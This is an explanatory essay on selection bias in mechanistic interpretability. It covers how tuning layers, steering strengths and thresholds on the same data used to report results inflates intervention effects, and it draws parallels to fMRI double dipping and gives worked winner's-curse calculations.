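# Circularity in interpretability: when layers, thresholds and steering strengths are tuned on the intervention results being reported

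## What makes an intervention result circular?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output. A network's internal mechanisms are learned in training, not designed, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides that work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. Interventions are mostly used for testing. A researcher changes something inside the model while it runs and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

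An intervention result is circular when researchers use the same measurements to choose the intervention and to test it. If a researcher tries many interventions and reports the largest effect, that effect is large partly because it was selected for its size. Statisticians call this circular analysis, or double dipping, and neuroscientists and psychologists were debating it well before language models were steered.

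### Activations and three ways to change them

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Within a layer, several attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block called the MLP processes each token separately. Activations are the numbers these parts produce on a particular input, so they vary with the prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

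Ablation removes the contribution of a component, such as an induction head. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated pattern. If A came before B earlier in the text and A appears again, they raise the probability of B. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes the mechanism as a composition of two heads. To test such a head, a researcher gives the model repeated sequences, sets the head's output to zero and records how far the probability of B falls. Researchers came to rely on this test because inspecting attention patterns had misled them. A head can attend to the expected words without affecting the answer, a lesson that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) draws from the history of the method.

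Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with Rome. A researcher saves an activation from the first run and copies it into the same place in the second. If the model now answers Paris, the copied activation carried information that determined the answer.

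Steering adds a direction. The usual recipe, which *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) follows, starts with a subtraction: take the activations on prompts about a concept *c*, subtract the activations on neutral prompts, and call the difference *v_c*. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of that vector at some layer ℓ:

*h′_ℓ* = *h_ℓ* + α · *v_c*

Here *h_ℓ* is the original activation and α is the steering strength. With a "bread" vector, a moderate α shifts the model's answers towards bread, a negative α shifts them away from it, and a very large α makes the model produce incoherent text.

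### How a sweep becomes a headline number

For each of these operations, the analyst has to choose a layer, the token positions at which to intervene and, for steering, the strength and sign of the push. Someone looking for a circuit sets a threshold for which components count as part of it, and someone training a sparse autoencoder decides how few features may be active at once. The analyst also chooses a metric, which might be a probability, a log-probability or an accuracy. If the output is free text, a second language model usually grades it. A setting is one combination of all these choices.

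Even "remove the head" can mean different things. Zero ablation removes everything the head contributes, while mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average and so removes only what varies from input to input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used zero ablation partly because a sensible average is hard to define for long, varied mathematics problems. Results also depend on how the ablation is coded. One natural way to write it zeroes part of the attention block's output after the block has mixed its heads together, so it isolates no single head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), the effects from this version had almost no correlation (r = 0.057) with those from a corrected version, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. This was a coding error rather than a legitimate choice of method, but it shows how much a line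 of code that few readers will ever see can change the results.

A single reported figure can depend on several choices, as an experiment on introspection shows. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations, steered them with concept vectors, and asked whether they noticed anything. A trial counted as a success if the answer reported an injected thought and named the right concept. Control trials had no injection. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time "in the appropriate layer and with the appropriate strength".

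Nobody knows the appropriate layer beforehand, so researchers have to try many. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, a follow-up on open models, covers 15 layers and 5 strengths for a Qwen model (75 combinations) and 8 layers and 9 strengths for a Llama model (72 combinations). Each combination has its own success rate, and it is natural to report the highest.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) discloses this step. The team found that steering at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B's 62 layers, with strength 4, gave the highest rate of correct detection and naming, as judged by a language model. They then used that setting throughout, apart from stated exceptions. Gemma also did best on the task among open models of similar size, which gave them a reason to prefer it. For part of the analysis, the team split 500 concepts into successes and failures at a detection rate of 32%.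 They had tried a range of cut-offs and kept the one that best separated the two groups in activation space under cross-validation.

All of these decisions are reasonable, but they can inflate the reported success rate. Suppose all 75 combinations had a true success rate of 10%, and each was tested on 50 independent trials. The best of them would typically show about 20% by luck alone. In real sweeps, some layers surely do work better than others, so the winning rate reflects both a real advantage and luck. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure the winning setting again on trials that weren't used to choose it.

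In the same study, Gemma never reported an injected thought under the standard prompt when nothing was injected. Layer and strength don't affect trials without an injection, so tuning them could not have changed this false-positive rate of 0%. Luck in picking layer 37 could therefore raise the detection rate, but it could hardly account for all the detections.

### What circularity distorts

Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and three other methodologists, who had taken different sides in the neuroscience dispute, later agreed in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* that an analysis is circular if it rests on data "selected for showing the effect of interest, or a related effect". By this definition, an intervention result is circular when the same measurements are used to choose the setting and to report the effect.

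Selection alone does not make a result circular. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call selective analysis "perfectly justified" so long as the result would be statistically independent of the selection criterion if there were no real effect. A layer that researchers fix before the experiment meets this condition, as does one they choose on one set of prompts and test on another. Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish circularity from a milder problem, selective reporting of accurate results. If researchers present only their best layer but measure its effect on new prompts, their report is accurate but incomplete.

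The intervention also remains causal however its settings were chosen. If a researcher adds a vector and the model's text changes, the vector caused the change, even if the researcher tried many layers to find one that worked. On a fixed prompt with random sampling turned off, repeating the run should produce the same change. The noise that can bias selection comes from which prompts were in the set, which words the model sampled, and how the judge graded borderline answers. Circularity therefore threatens the conclusions people draw from the change, and there are three to distinguish.

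One of the three is the size of the effect, as in the imaginary sweep with its 10% and 20%. It has the simplest remedy.

Selection can also exaggerate specificity, the claim that an effect comes from the concept or component in question rather than from general disruption. Researchers often select for specificity directly. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) measures a head's selectivity as the damage that ablating it does to a target family of tasks, minus the largest damage it does to any other family, and keeps the heads with the highest scores. A head can score highly because it really is selective, but its score also rises if the target prompts happened to be easy to disrupt and the others hard. The top heads will therefore tend to look more specialised than they are on the data used to rank them.

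Ablating a head can have a large effect even if the head is not specific to the task being studied. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes ranking 144 heads on one half of the data and measuring them again on the other half. The two rankings nearly coincided (rank correlation 0.974). On the second half, the top five heads had a larger average effect than random heads or heads from the same layers (p = 0.001 for both comparisons). The effect was real and it replicated, but the heads' specificity to the task was not robust. Stopping at replication would have led to a confident label for heads whose role remained unclear.

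The most ambitious conclusion is that researchers have found the mechanism behind a behaviour. Lindsey declines to draw it because concept injection establishes only a causal link between internal states and self-reports, and several quite shallow mechanisms could produce that link. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two reasons why such claims fail. The first is estimation error, which includes noise and uncorrected multiple comparisons and can be handled with ordinary statistics. The second is non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well, often because the network has redundant pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour. A search that stops at the first explanation to pass its test can then find a different mechanism depending on where it began. Fresh data reduces estimation error but does not resolve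 non-identifiability.

### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists encountered this problem in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers can't discuss every voxel, so they choose a region of interest to study. Choosing voxels because they respond, and then reporting the strength of that response, is much like choosing a layer because steering works there and then reporting how well it works.

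Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the danger of circularity with a standard analysis. Volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team tested whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex revealed which judgement a person was making. They first used all the scans to pick voxels that responded differently between any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the judgement and the category of object more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They got equivalent results when they put random numbers through the same procedure.

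When they repeated the work with independent voxel selection, accuracy dropped to chance for both the random numbers and the judgement task. Accuracy for object category fell to about 75% and stayed significant. The apparent judgement-task effect had been spurious and the object-category effect real but exaggerated, and readers could not have told this from the original figures. The voxel selection had already used the even runs, so splitting the data into odd and even runs did not make the test independent. An interpretability study has the same flaw if it chooses its layer on all its prompts and sets some aside only for the final measurement.

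Their other example is more relevant to the worry about specificity. They simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and ignored C and D. They then searched for voxels with more activity in A than in D, correcting properly for the number of tests. The search found the right region, but it included some voxels at the edge because noise had raised their response to A. As a result, the region appeared to respond more to A than to B. This false difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, when about 5 would be expected.

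Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since a claim may not depend on the distorted number.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, came at the matter from the published figures. Several papers reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality or emotion. Noisy instruments put a ceiling on such figures, because

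*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

With reliabilities of about 0.8 for questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI, even a perfect relationship should produce an observed correlation of only about 0.74. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the behavioural measure, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels. When Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure with ten subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, it produced very high correlations. They also found a set of shares whose values correlated at −0.87 with temperatures on Adak Island in Alaska, by checking 3,315 shares over ten trading days and keeping those with the strongest correlations.

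The article, which had first circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", annoyed a lot of people. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called the argument overstated and its valid points already familiar to the field. Matthew Lieberman and co-authors argued that the correlations merely described the outcome of a significance test and that no one had meant them as estimates of strength. In *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”* (2009), Vul and colleagues quoted passages in which researchers had used them as estimates of strength, including one that compared the 74% of variance explained by a brain measure with the 16% explained by a questionnaire. They also noted that the commentators all accepted that the correlations were inflated. The extent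 of the inflation was less clear. They knew of only one reanalysis, by Russell Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford, in which a correlation of about 0.81 dropped to about 0.56, reducing the variance explained from roughly 66% to 31%.

Researchers still disagreed about how much circularity mattered, and the defenders had a reasonable argument. If a researcher corrects properly for the number of places searched, a significant result does show that an effect exists somewhere, even though its apparent size is unreliable. Thomas Nichols added, in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, that the bias shrinks towards zero as the true effect grows relative to the noise. The paper's five contributors agreed that slight distortions were common and severe errors less so, and that nobody should discourage exploration. They disagreed about whether a paper should ever print a circular estimate,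 even with a warning. Likewise, a layer sweep with a suitable correction can establish that steering works at some layer, but it still gives a poor estimate of how well steering works.

### Flexibility without fishing

Psychologists have confronted a related problem with analysis choices that never appear in the published paper. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) set out to prove something impossible. They played 20 undergraduates either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth (p = 0.040). The participants and statistics were real, but the result depended on analysis choices that the first write-up left out.

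Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn then simulated four such choices on random data, with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. Picking among two outcome measures and their average raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding ten participants per group when the first test failed raised it to 7.7%. Choosing whether to control for gender raised it to 11.7%, and choosing whether to drop one of three conditions raised it to 12.6%. A researcher who used all four would find a significant effect in random data 60.7% of the time. Most of these choices have close counterparts in interpretability, such as switching from accuracy to log-probability, adding prompts until the effect appears, or leaving out concepts for which steering failed.

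Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that choosing an analysis in light of the data invalidates the p-value even when the researcher runs only one test. Let *y* be the data, φ the analysis choices and *T* the test. In a preregistered study, φ is fixed in advance and the test is *T*(*y*; φ). Someone who fishes runs many tests and reports the best. Gelman and Loken claim that most researchers do something between the two, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), where they run a single test but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently. They thought that describing the problem as fishing did damage, because researchers who know they ran only one analysis conclude that the problem doesn't apply to them.

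Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics problem when it concerns health care or the military. If the expected pattern appeared only among men, the researchers could say that men might be more ideological, and if it appeared only among women, that women might be more sensitive to context. Either analysis would seem the obvious one once the data were in. Similarly, an interpretability researcher might try steering on a few prompts, see it work in the middle layers, recall that middle layers are supposed to carry meaning, and run the full experiment there with the pilot prompts included. If the late layers had worked instead, the researcher could have explained the result by their proximity to the output.

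*Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes double dipping that spreads over months, as researchers alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary tests until they lose track of which came first. Experiments on language models add more choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that the possible combinations of prompt, model, decoding method, retries, parsing and metric multiply, and that many of these choices lack a principled default.

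Gelman and Loken say that the many possible comparisons would not be a huge problem if real differences were large, samples were large and measurement error was small. For example, an ablation that takes a model from 95% accuracy to 5% on thousands of varied prompts would be convincing under almost any method of choosing the head. But a steering effect of four percentage points on fifty prompts, reported at the best of 75 settings, would be in doubt because of how the setting was chosen.

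## How much does picking the best setting inflate an effect?

Suppose a researcher tries *K* settings. Each has a true effect μ_k, the average result it would give on an unlimited supply of prompts. A real experiment has a limited supply, so the researcher sees

*x_k* = μ_k + ε_k

where ε_k is sampling noise with an average of zero and a standard error of *s*. No single estimate has a bias. The bias enters when the researcher looks at all *K* estimates and reports the largest.

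### Why the largest estimate is too high

If every setting works equally well, only noise can give one of them the highest estimate. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) analyses the same problem among bidders at an auction: "Winning and having the largest error are the same event." With two independent settings, the larger estimate falls below the true effect only if both estimates are too low, which happens about a quarter of the time. With ten, all the estimates are too low in about one sweep in a thousand.

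The argument does not need equal effects. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on selection bias in randomised experiments, derives the general version from Jensen's inequality. Taking a maximum is a convex operation, so the average of the largest estimate is at least as big as the largest of the averages:

E[max *x_k*] ≥ max μ_k

This gives the direction of the bias but not its size. For equal true effects, a theorem in the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) supplies a ceiling:

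E[max ε_k] ≤ *s* √(2 ln *K*)

For any positive number *t*, the exponential of *t* times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of *t* times each error. If the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, each of the *K* terms in that sum averages at most exp(*t*²*s*²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* bounds the average largest error by (ln *K*)/*t* + *ts*²/2, which is smallest when *t* = √(2 ln *K*)/*s* and then equals *s*√(2 ln *K*). The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent, so the bound also holds for settings tested on the same prompts. If the true effects differ, the average of the largest estimate is at most the largest true effect plus the same term. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Expected Soft Maxima of Gaussian Processes* (2026) includes this version.

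*Valuing Winners* notes that the literature measures how far the best estimate is "too high" against either the best true effect in the sweep or the true effect of the selected setting. A reader who wants to know how well steering works at layer 20 needs the second comparison, which is what "selection optimism" refers to. That gap is at least as large on average, because the selected setting may not have the best true effect. The ceiling still applies, since the selected setting's error can't exceed the largest error in the sweep.

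### 256 settings and 100 prompts

Testing 8 steering strengths at each of a model's 32 layers gives 256 settings. If each is scored on 100 yes/no prompts and steering does nothing, so that the true rate of "yes" is 50% everywhere, each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. Picking the setting with the highest rate then inflates the effect by at most √(2 ln 256) ≈ 3.33 standard errors on average, or 16.7 points.

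The expected inflation is somewhat lower. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the expected maximum of *K* independent standard normal values:

*m_K* ≈ (0.2069 ln ln *K* + 0.942)⁴

For 256 settings, *m_K* is 2.82, so the best setting should score about 14 points too high. Even if the intervention has no effect, the best result should be near 64%. Testing 64 successes out of 100 against a rate of 50%, without accounting for the search, would give a p-value of about 0.007.

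The same source's formula for how much the maximum varies between sweeps gives only about 2 points in this example. If a second team repeated the whole sweep on new prompts and reported its own best setting, it would probably also get about 64%, and both figures would be too high. But the winning layers and strengths would usually differ, so a replication has to test the original winning setting rather than run a new search.

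With 1,000 prompts, the standard error drops to 1.6 points and the expected inflation to about 4.5 points. With 5 prompts, the normal approximation fails because it gives a best rate above 100%, but we can calculate the probabilities directly. Each setting has a 1 in 32 chance of scoring 5 out of 5, so about eight of the 256 should be perfect, and the chance that none is perfect is roughly 3 in 10,000.

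The table repeats the calculation for other sweeps, again with a true rate of 50% everywhere and independent noise.

| Settings tried | Expected inflation, in standard errors | Ceiling √(2 ln *K*) | Inflation with 100 prompts | Inflation with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 8.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 75 | 2.40 | 2.94 | 12.0 points | 3.8 points |
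| 256 | 2.82 | 3.33 | 14.1 points | 4.5 points |
| 4,960 | 3.68 | 4.13 | 18.4 points | 5.8 points |

People often use the ceiling as if it were the expected value. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, warn that this is safe only for large *K*. With four settings, it overstates the inflation by more than half. In the imaginary introspection sweep, the standard error is 4.2 points, so the 2.4 standard errors in the row for 75 settings add about 10 points, which accounts for the doubled success rate.

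The number of settings, *K*, affects the inflation less than the number of prompts does. If the researcher also tried four independent metrics, making 1,024 settings, the inflation with 100 prompts would rise from 14 points to about 16. Quadrupling the number of prompts would halve the inflation. A researcher who has lost count of the settings can therefore still estimate the inflation roughly from a rough guess at *K*, but needs an accurate sample size.

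### What shrinks the bias

The 14 points are close to a worst case, because real settings are neither independent nor equally good.

Researchers usually test all their settings on the same prompts. A prompt that is easy to steer at layer 14 is probably easy at layer 15 too, so a lucky batch of prompts raises both estimates together. Shared luck can't decide which setting wins. If the noise in any two settings has correlation ρ, only the unshared part drives the selection, and the expected inflation becomes

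*s* √(1 − ρ) *m_K*

In the example with 256 settings and 100 prompts, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the inflation from 14 points to 10, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 4.5. The shared error still raises or lowers every result in the sweep, but it averages to zero, and an ordinary margin of error accounts for it.

True differences between settings have a similar effect. Call the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real quality the reliability, λ, as *Decision System Engineering* does. If true effects and noise are both normally distributed, and the noise is independent, a result that Hu and Tang derive reduces to

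*s* √(1 − λ) *m_K*

As λ rises from zero to one, the winner's lead depends less on noise and more on its true effect. If the true effects in the example had a standard deviation of 15 points, three times the noise, λ would be 0.9 and the optimism would be 4.5 points. High reliability also explains how the ranking of 144 attention heads could stay almost the same from one half of the data to the other.

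Hu and Tang checked their version of this model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. Qwen models proposed four rewrites at a time. The team scored every rewrite on a large pool of items to compare a winner's measured lead over the average rewrite with its lead on other items. About half of the noise variance (44% to 60%) was specific to a single rewrite, and the rest was shared by the whole group. When they picked winners on 16 items, the lead on other items was 1% to 51% of the measured lead. Hu and Tang's model predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.06. They tested prompts, but the same calculation applies to activations.

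In a steering sweep, many early layers and weak strengths do nothing, while a cluster of middle layers works about equally well, so the effects seldom follow a bell curve. If 16 of the 256 settings have a true rate of 80% and the rest have 50%, the highest score almost always comes from one of those 16. Picking the best setting is then effectively a choice among 16, which inflates the reported rate by about 7 points. If instead one setting has a true rate of 90% and the rest have 50%, that setting almost always scores highest, and its score is barely inflated.

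Unequal noise makes the inflation worse. Some settings may have fewer scored outputs than others, for instance because the researcher discards incoherent text at high steering strengths. The rates for those settings are noisier, so they come out on top more often than their true effects warrant. In the auction version, a bidder with a perfect estimate facing nine noisy rivals wins only when all nine underestimate the value, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

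### What fresh prompts cost

With 100 prompts, a researcher might use 50 to choose the setting and the other 50 to measure its effect. Choosing the setting then doesn't inflate the test score, but the score's standard error rises from 5 points to 7.1, and its 95% margin of error from about ±10 points to ±14. If the chosen setting's true success rate is 60%, a test on 100 prompts would distinguish it from 50% a little under half the time, and a test on 50 prompts about a quarter of the time. The choice also gets worse, because the researcher ranks the settings on half as much data.

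Splitting the data is still worthwhile when no setting in the sweep works. The estimate from the data used to pick the setting misses the truth by about 14 points and is nearly always too high, while the estimate from held-out data typically misses by 7 in either direction. When one setting is clearly best, there is little bias to remove, and splitting makes the estimate less precise. As a rough guide, splitting in half gives the smaller typical error once the optimism exceeds one standard error of the full-sample estimate. However, a researcher can't know the optimism beforehand, and errors in the same direction across many papers mislead a field more than errors of the same size in both directions.

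After 19 rounds of rewriting an instruction on 16 items, Hu and Tang scored the first and current versions on 64 items that had not been used for selection. Using separate items removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error was as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

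### Studies that measured the difference

Few researchers have reported the same intervention effect with and without reuse of data. The closest case is Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*. They steered two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama and Aya, towards six traits such as conscientiousness, and measured the rise in the probability of the yes/no answer that fits the trait. Each model has 32 layers, so there are 4,960 ways to choose three to steer. They chose the best fixed set of three twice, once using the test prompts and once using separate prompts, and scored both choices on the test prompts.

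The recycled choice looked better by 0 to 1.6 percentage points on Llama and by 0 to 3.8 on Aya. For six of the twelve combinations of model and trait, the two scores were identical to one decimal place. The largest gap, 14.9 points versus 11.1, was for the trait where only eight test prompts left room for improvement.

If the 4,960 triples of layers had been independent and equally good, the expected inflation would have been 3.7 standard errors. But they were not independent, because many triples share one or two layers and the steering vectors in the most effective middle layers point in similar directions (average cosine similarity 0.65 on Llama and 0.61 on Aya). The outcome was also a probability, which is less noisy than a yes or no. Nelwan and Wicaksono set the schedule for steering strength in advance, so their comparison shows only the inflation from choosing layers. Inflation could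 be larger in a sweep over both layers and strengths, with a language model grading free text.

A smaller check supports the same conclusion. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) compares a layer chosen on 100 held-out examples with the best layer in an exhaustive sweep. Their scores differed by at most 0.3 points in four comparisons.

More evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information out of activations. Unlike steering, probing changes nothing inside the model, but choosing the best layer poses the same statistical problem in both. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) puts the resulting inflation at no more than 0.010 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. *GateWatch* (2026), on cheap monitors for language models, reports that an earlier version of its analysis picked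 one setting for each method by its test accuracy. Picking on validation data instead lowered average accuracy over 24 tasks by 0 to 1.4 points and left the ranking of the methods unchanged.

In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the top three layers of each model differed by less than 0.015 in the correlation being measured, so choosing one over another made little difference. Scores on a separate test split differed from the validation scores by 4.3% on average and 14.1% at most. The test scores were lower in nine of twelve models, as would be expected if selection had inflated the validation scores, but chance alone would produce nine or more about 7% of the time.

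Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found larger errors. They probed models trained on electrical recordings of the brain, in 36 combinations of model, dataset and starting weights. Choosing the layer by its test score raised the best result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case, again on a scale from 0 to 1. In nine of the 36 combinations, an intermediate layer chosen by test score beat the model's output layer, but one chosen on validation data did worse than the output layer. In one of these cases, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139 on a dataset with 159 test recordings from only four people. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so the effective sample was probably much smaller than 159.

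*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a check for inflation from tuning that is weaker than it looks. The paper studies whether a model's activations can be used to tell if its answer is correct. The team used nested cross-validation, in which an outer loop sets aside a fifth of the data for testing, an inner loop chooses the settings using only the rest, and the process repeats until every fifth has served as the test. The nested score for Qwen2-7B was 0.905, against 0.910 for standard cross-validation. For GPT-2-Large it was 0.788, against 0.761. Cho and colleagues conclude that tuning "does not inflate performance".

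The comparison can't support that conclusion. The inner loop tried ten sizes for the probe's subspace, from 1 to 16 dimensions. The standard arm used 8 dimensions throughout, so its score was not the best of a sweep. Subtracting the nested score from it therefore measures how well 8 dimensions did compared with a tuned number. On GPT-2-Large, 8 seems to have been a poor choice, which would explain a "bias" of −0.026, in the opposite direction to selection optimism. The protocol also lists only the number of dimensions as searched, although the paper's main results use the best layer for each model. Measuring the optimism would have required comparing the nested score with the highest score from the same search over layers and dimensions.

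The biggest gaps appear when someone repeatedly uses the same small set of examples to choose between versions. In the preregistered part of their study, Hu and Tang let models revise an instruction over and over, keeping a revision whenever it scored better on a fixed set. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Sixteen times as much data should cut the noise by a factor of four, and the gap shrank by roughly that much.

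The same paper found inflated gains with GEPA, a published tool that improves prompts automatically. Using 16 validation items, GEPA appeared to gain 38.8 points on a question-classification task, but the real gain was 19.2. On school mathematics it appeared to gain 6.2 points, but the prompt it chose was 0.9 points worse. An interpretability researcher who spends weeks adjusting a steering vector against the same twenty prompts is doing something similar by hand, without a record of how many versions they tried.

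### Optimism that fresh data does not remove

Measuring the chosen setting again on new prompts removes sampling optimism because it replaces the favorable error that helped the setting win with a new error that averages to zero. It doesn't correct for the freedom the researcher had in deciding what the effect means.

A researcher might build a steering vector from honest and dishonest statements, test it on ten outcome measures, and find that only the rate of hedging changes. Hedging is easy to portray as evasion, so the researcher reports that the vector controls honesty. If hedging drops again on fresh prompts, the researcher has an unbiased estimate of that drop, but still hasn't tested whether a model that hedges less is more honest.

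This is related to Gelman and Loken's forking paths problem, which fresh data partly solves. If the researcher fixes the analysis before looking at the new prompts, the new p-value is valid, though it doesn't establish that the measured quantity supports the claim. If the researcher changes the metric or the exclusions after seeing the fresh results, the p-value is no longer valid either, because the test data has been used for tuning.

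*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for intervention experiments, and warns that they are too optimistic if someone scans many components and reports the best without a correction. In one experiment, Asiaee compressed a small network that recognises handwritten digits and measured how often the compressed version matched the original when some internal values were replaced with values from another image. The two agreed about 98% of the time when each value was swapped with probability 0.1, and about 56% of the time when the probability was 0.5. Both estimates are sound, and more images would only make them more precise. Whether the compressed network is "faithful" depends on which swaps the researcher thinks the word should cover, and a researcher can make that choice after seeing both results. Asiaee therefore presents the method as a way to handle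 only estimation error.

A faulty measure can inflate an effect even when the sample is split. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts the benefit of every possible treatment. The predictions are accurate for most treatments but far too high in one region. The treatment with the highest predicted benefit comes from that region, and its real benefit is zero. Splitting the sample does not help, because the predictions are wrong in the same region in both halves.

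An automated judge could cause the same problem in a steering study. Suppose it gives high scores to text that keeps repeating the target concept, even when the text is incoherent. A search over steering strengths will then select one that produces such text. The scores will stay high on new prompts if the same judge is used, but people reading the outputs would notice the problem at once.

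## How do steering studies choose their layer and strength?

Most steering teams now filter out incoherent text before they pick a setting. The filter is one step in a fairly standard procedure.

### The usual sweep

The examples used to build a steering vector often come in pairs. One question in a common dataset for short-sightedness is whether the model would rather take a quiz now for $1 or next week for $2. The researcher attaches the impatient answer and then the patient one to each question, and averages the differences in activations to get one vector for each layer. The researcher then sweeps over layers and strengths and scores each combination.

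Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, warn that a judge may count the nonsense produced by strong steering as hallucination. Researchers therefore discard the settings that do too much damage and keep the highest-scoring of the rest.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) ran a typical sweep when they compared five steering methods in *SteeringSafety*. They tried every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth and, for the methods that add a vector, every whole-number strength from −3 to 3. In a 32-layer model, that comes to about 60 settings. They also ran each setting on ordinary instructions and dropped it if it shifted the model's next-token predictions by an average KL divergence (a measure of the distance between two probability distributions) of more than 0.1. They kept the remaining setting that did best on validation data.

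In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which steers attention heads instead of whole layers, to make models more truthful. They ranked the heads by how accurately a linear probe on each one separated true answers from false ones in validation data, then tried different numbers of heads and different strengths. Nina Rimsky and colleagues developed contrastive activation addition (CAA), the averaging recipe above, and tested every layer at strengths of +1 and −1. They judged layers by the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, according to *AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues looked for the direction behind a model's refusals and selected it by its validation score. Siu and colleagues took both their grid search and their KL limit from that work. For AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, Zhengxuan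 Wu and colleagues tuned the strength for each concept on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

Tuning on separate data is therefore an old idea in this field. Practice still varies widely, and a reader usually has to check an appendix to learn what a team did.

### What researchers tuned on in 2026

The simplest protection against selection optimism is to fix a setting before the experiment. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) added steering vectors to a model's activations during fine-tuning and left them out at test time. They always steered just past the middle of the network. They used one small Qwen model and one set of school mathematics problems to choose the strength and how to combine the vector with the activations, training on 6,000 examples and validating on the rest. They then reused those choices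 for every other model and dataset. In an appendix, they list what they fixed in advance and what they selected, and state that no reported number comes from a per-model search over layers.

The preset layer suited some models better than others. Chen and colleagues' main method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 11 of 12 combinations of Qwen model and dataset, but on Llama-3.2-3B the average gain over four datasets was only 0.23 percentage points. When they later compared layers on the mathematics problems, layers 10, 13 and 19 all beat ordinary fine-tuning on Llama, but the preset layer 15 did not. The main table gives the results for layer 15, so it probably understates how much the method can improve Llama. For a new model, they recommend short training runs at several candidate layers, scored on 500 training examples. This procedure found a good layer for both Qwen and Llama without test data.

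Chen and colleagues were less strict in a follow-up on programming problems, where the usual vector had done little. They built a new vector from the difference between solutions that passed the tests and solutions that failed, and tried it at three strengths. Accuracy was 64.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 65.2%, 66.0% and 65.4% at the three strengths. They describe the 66.0% as the study's first improvement on this dataset beyond noise. That figure comes from the best of the three strengths, and on a test set of 500 problems it amounts to six more correct solutions than ordinary fine-tuning.

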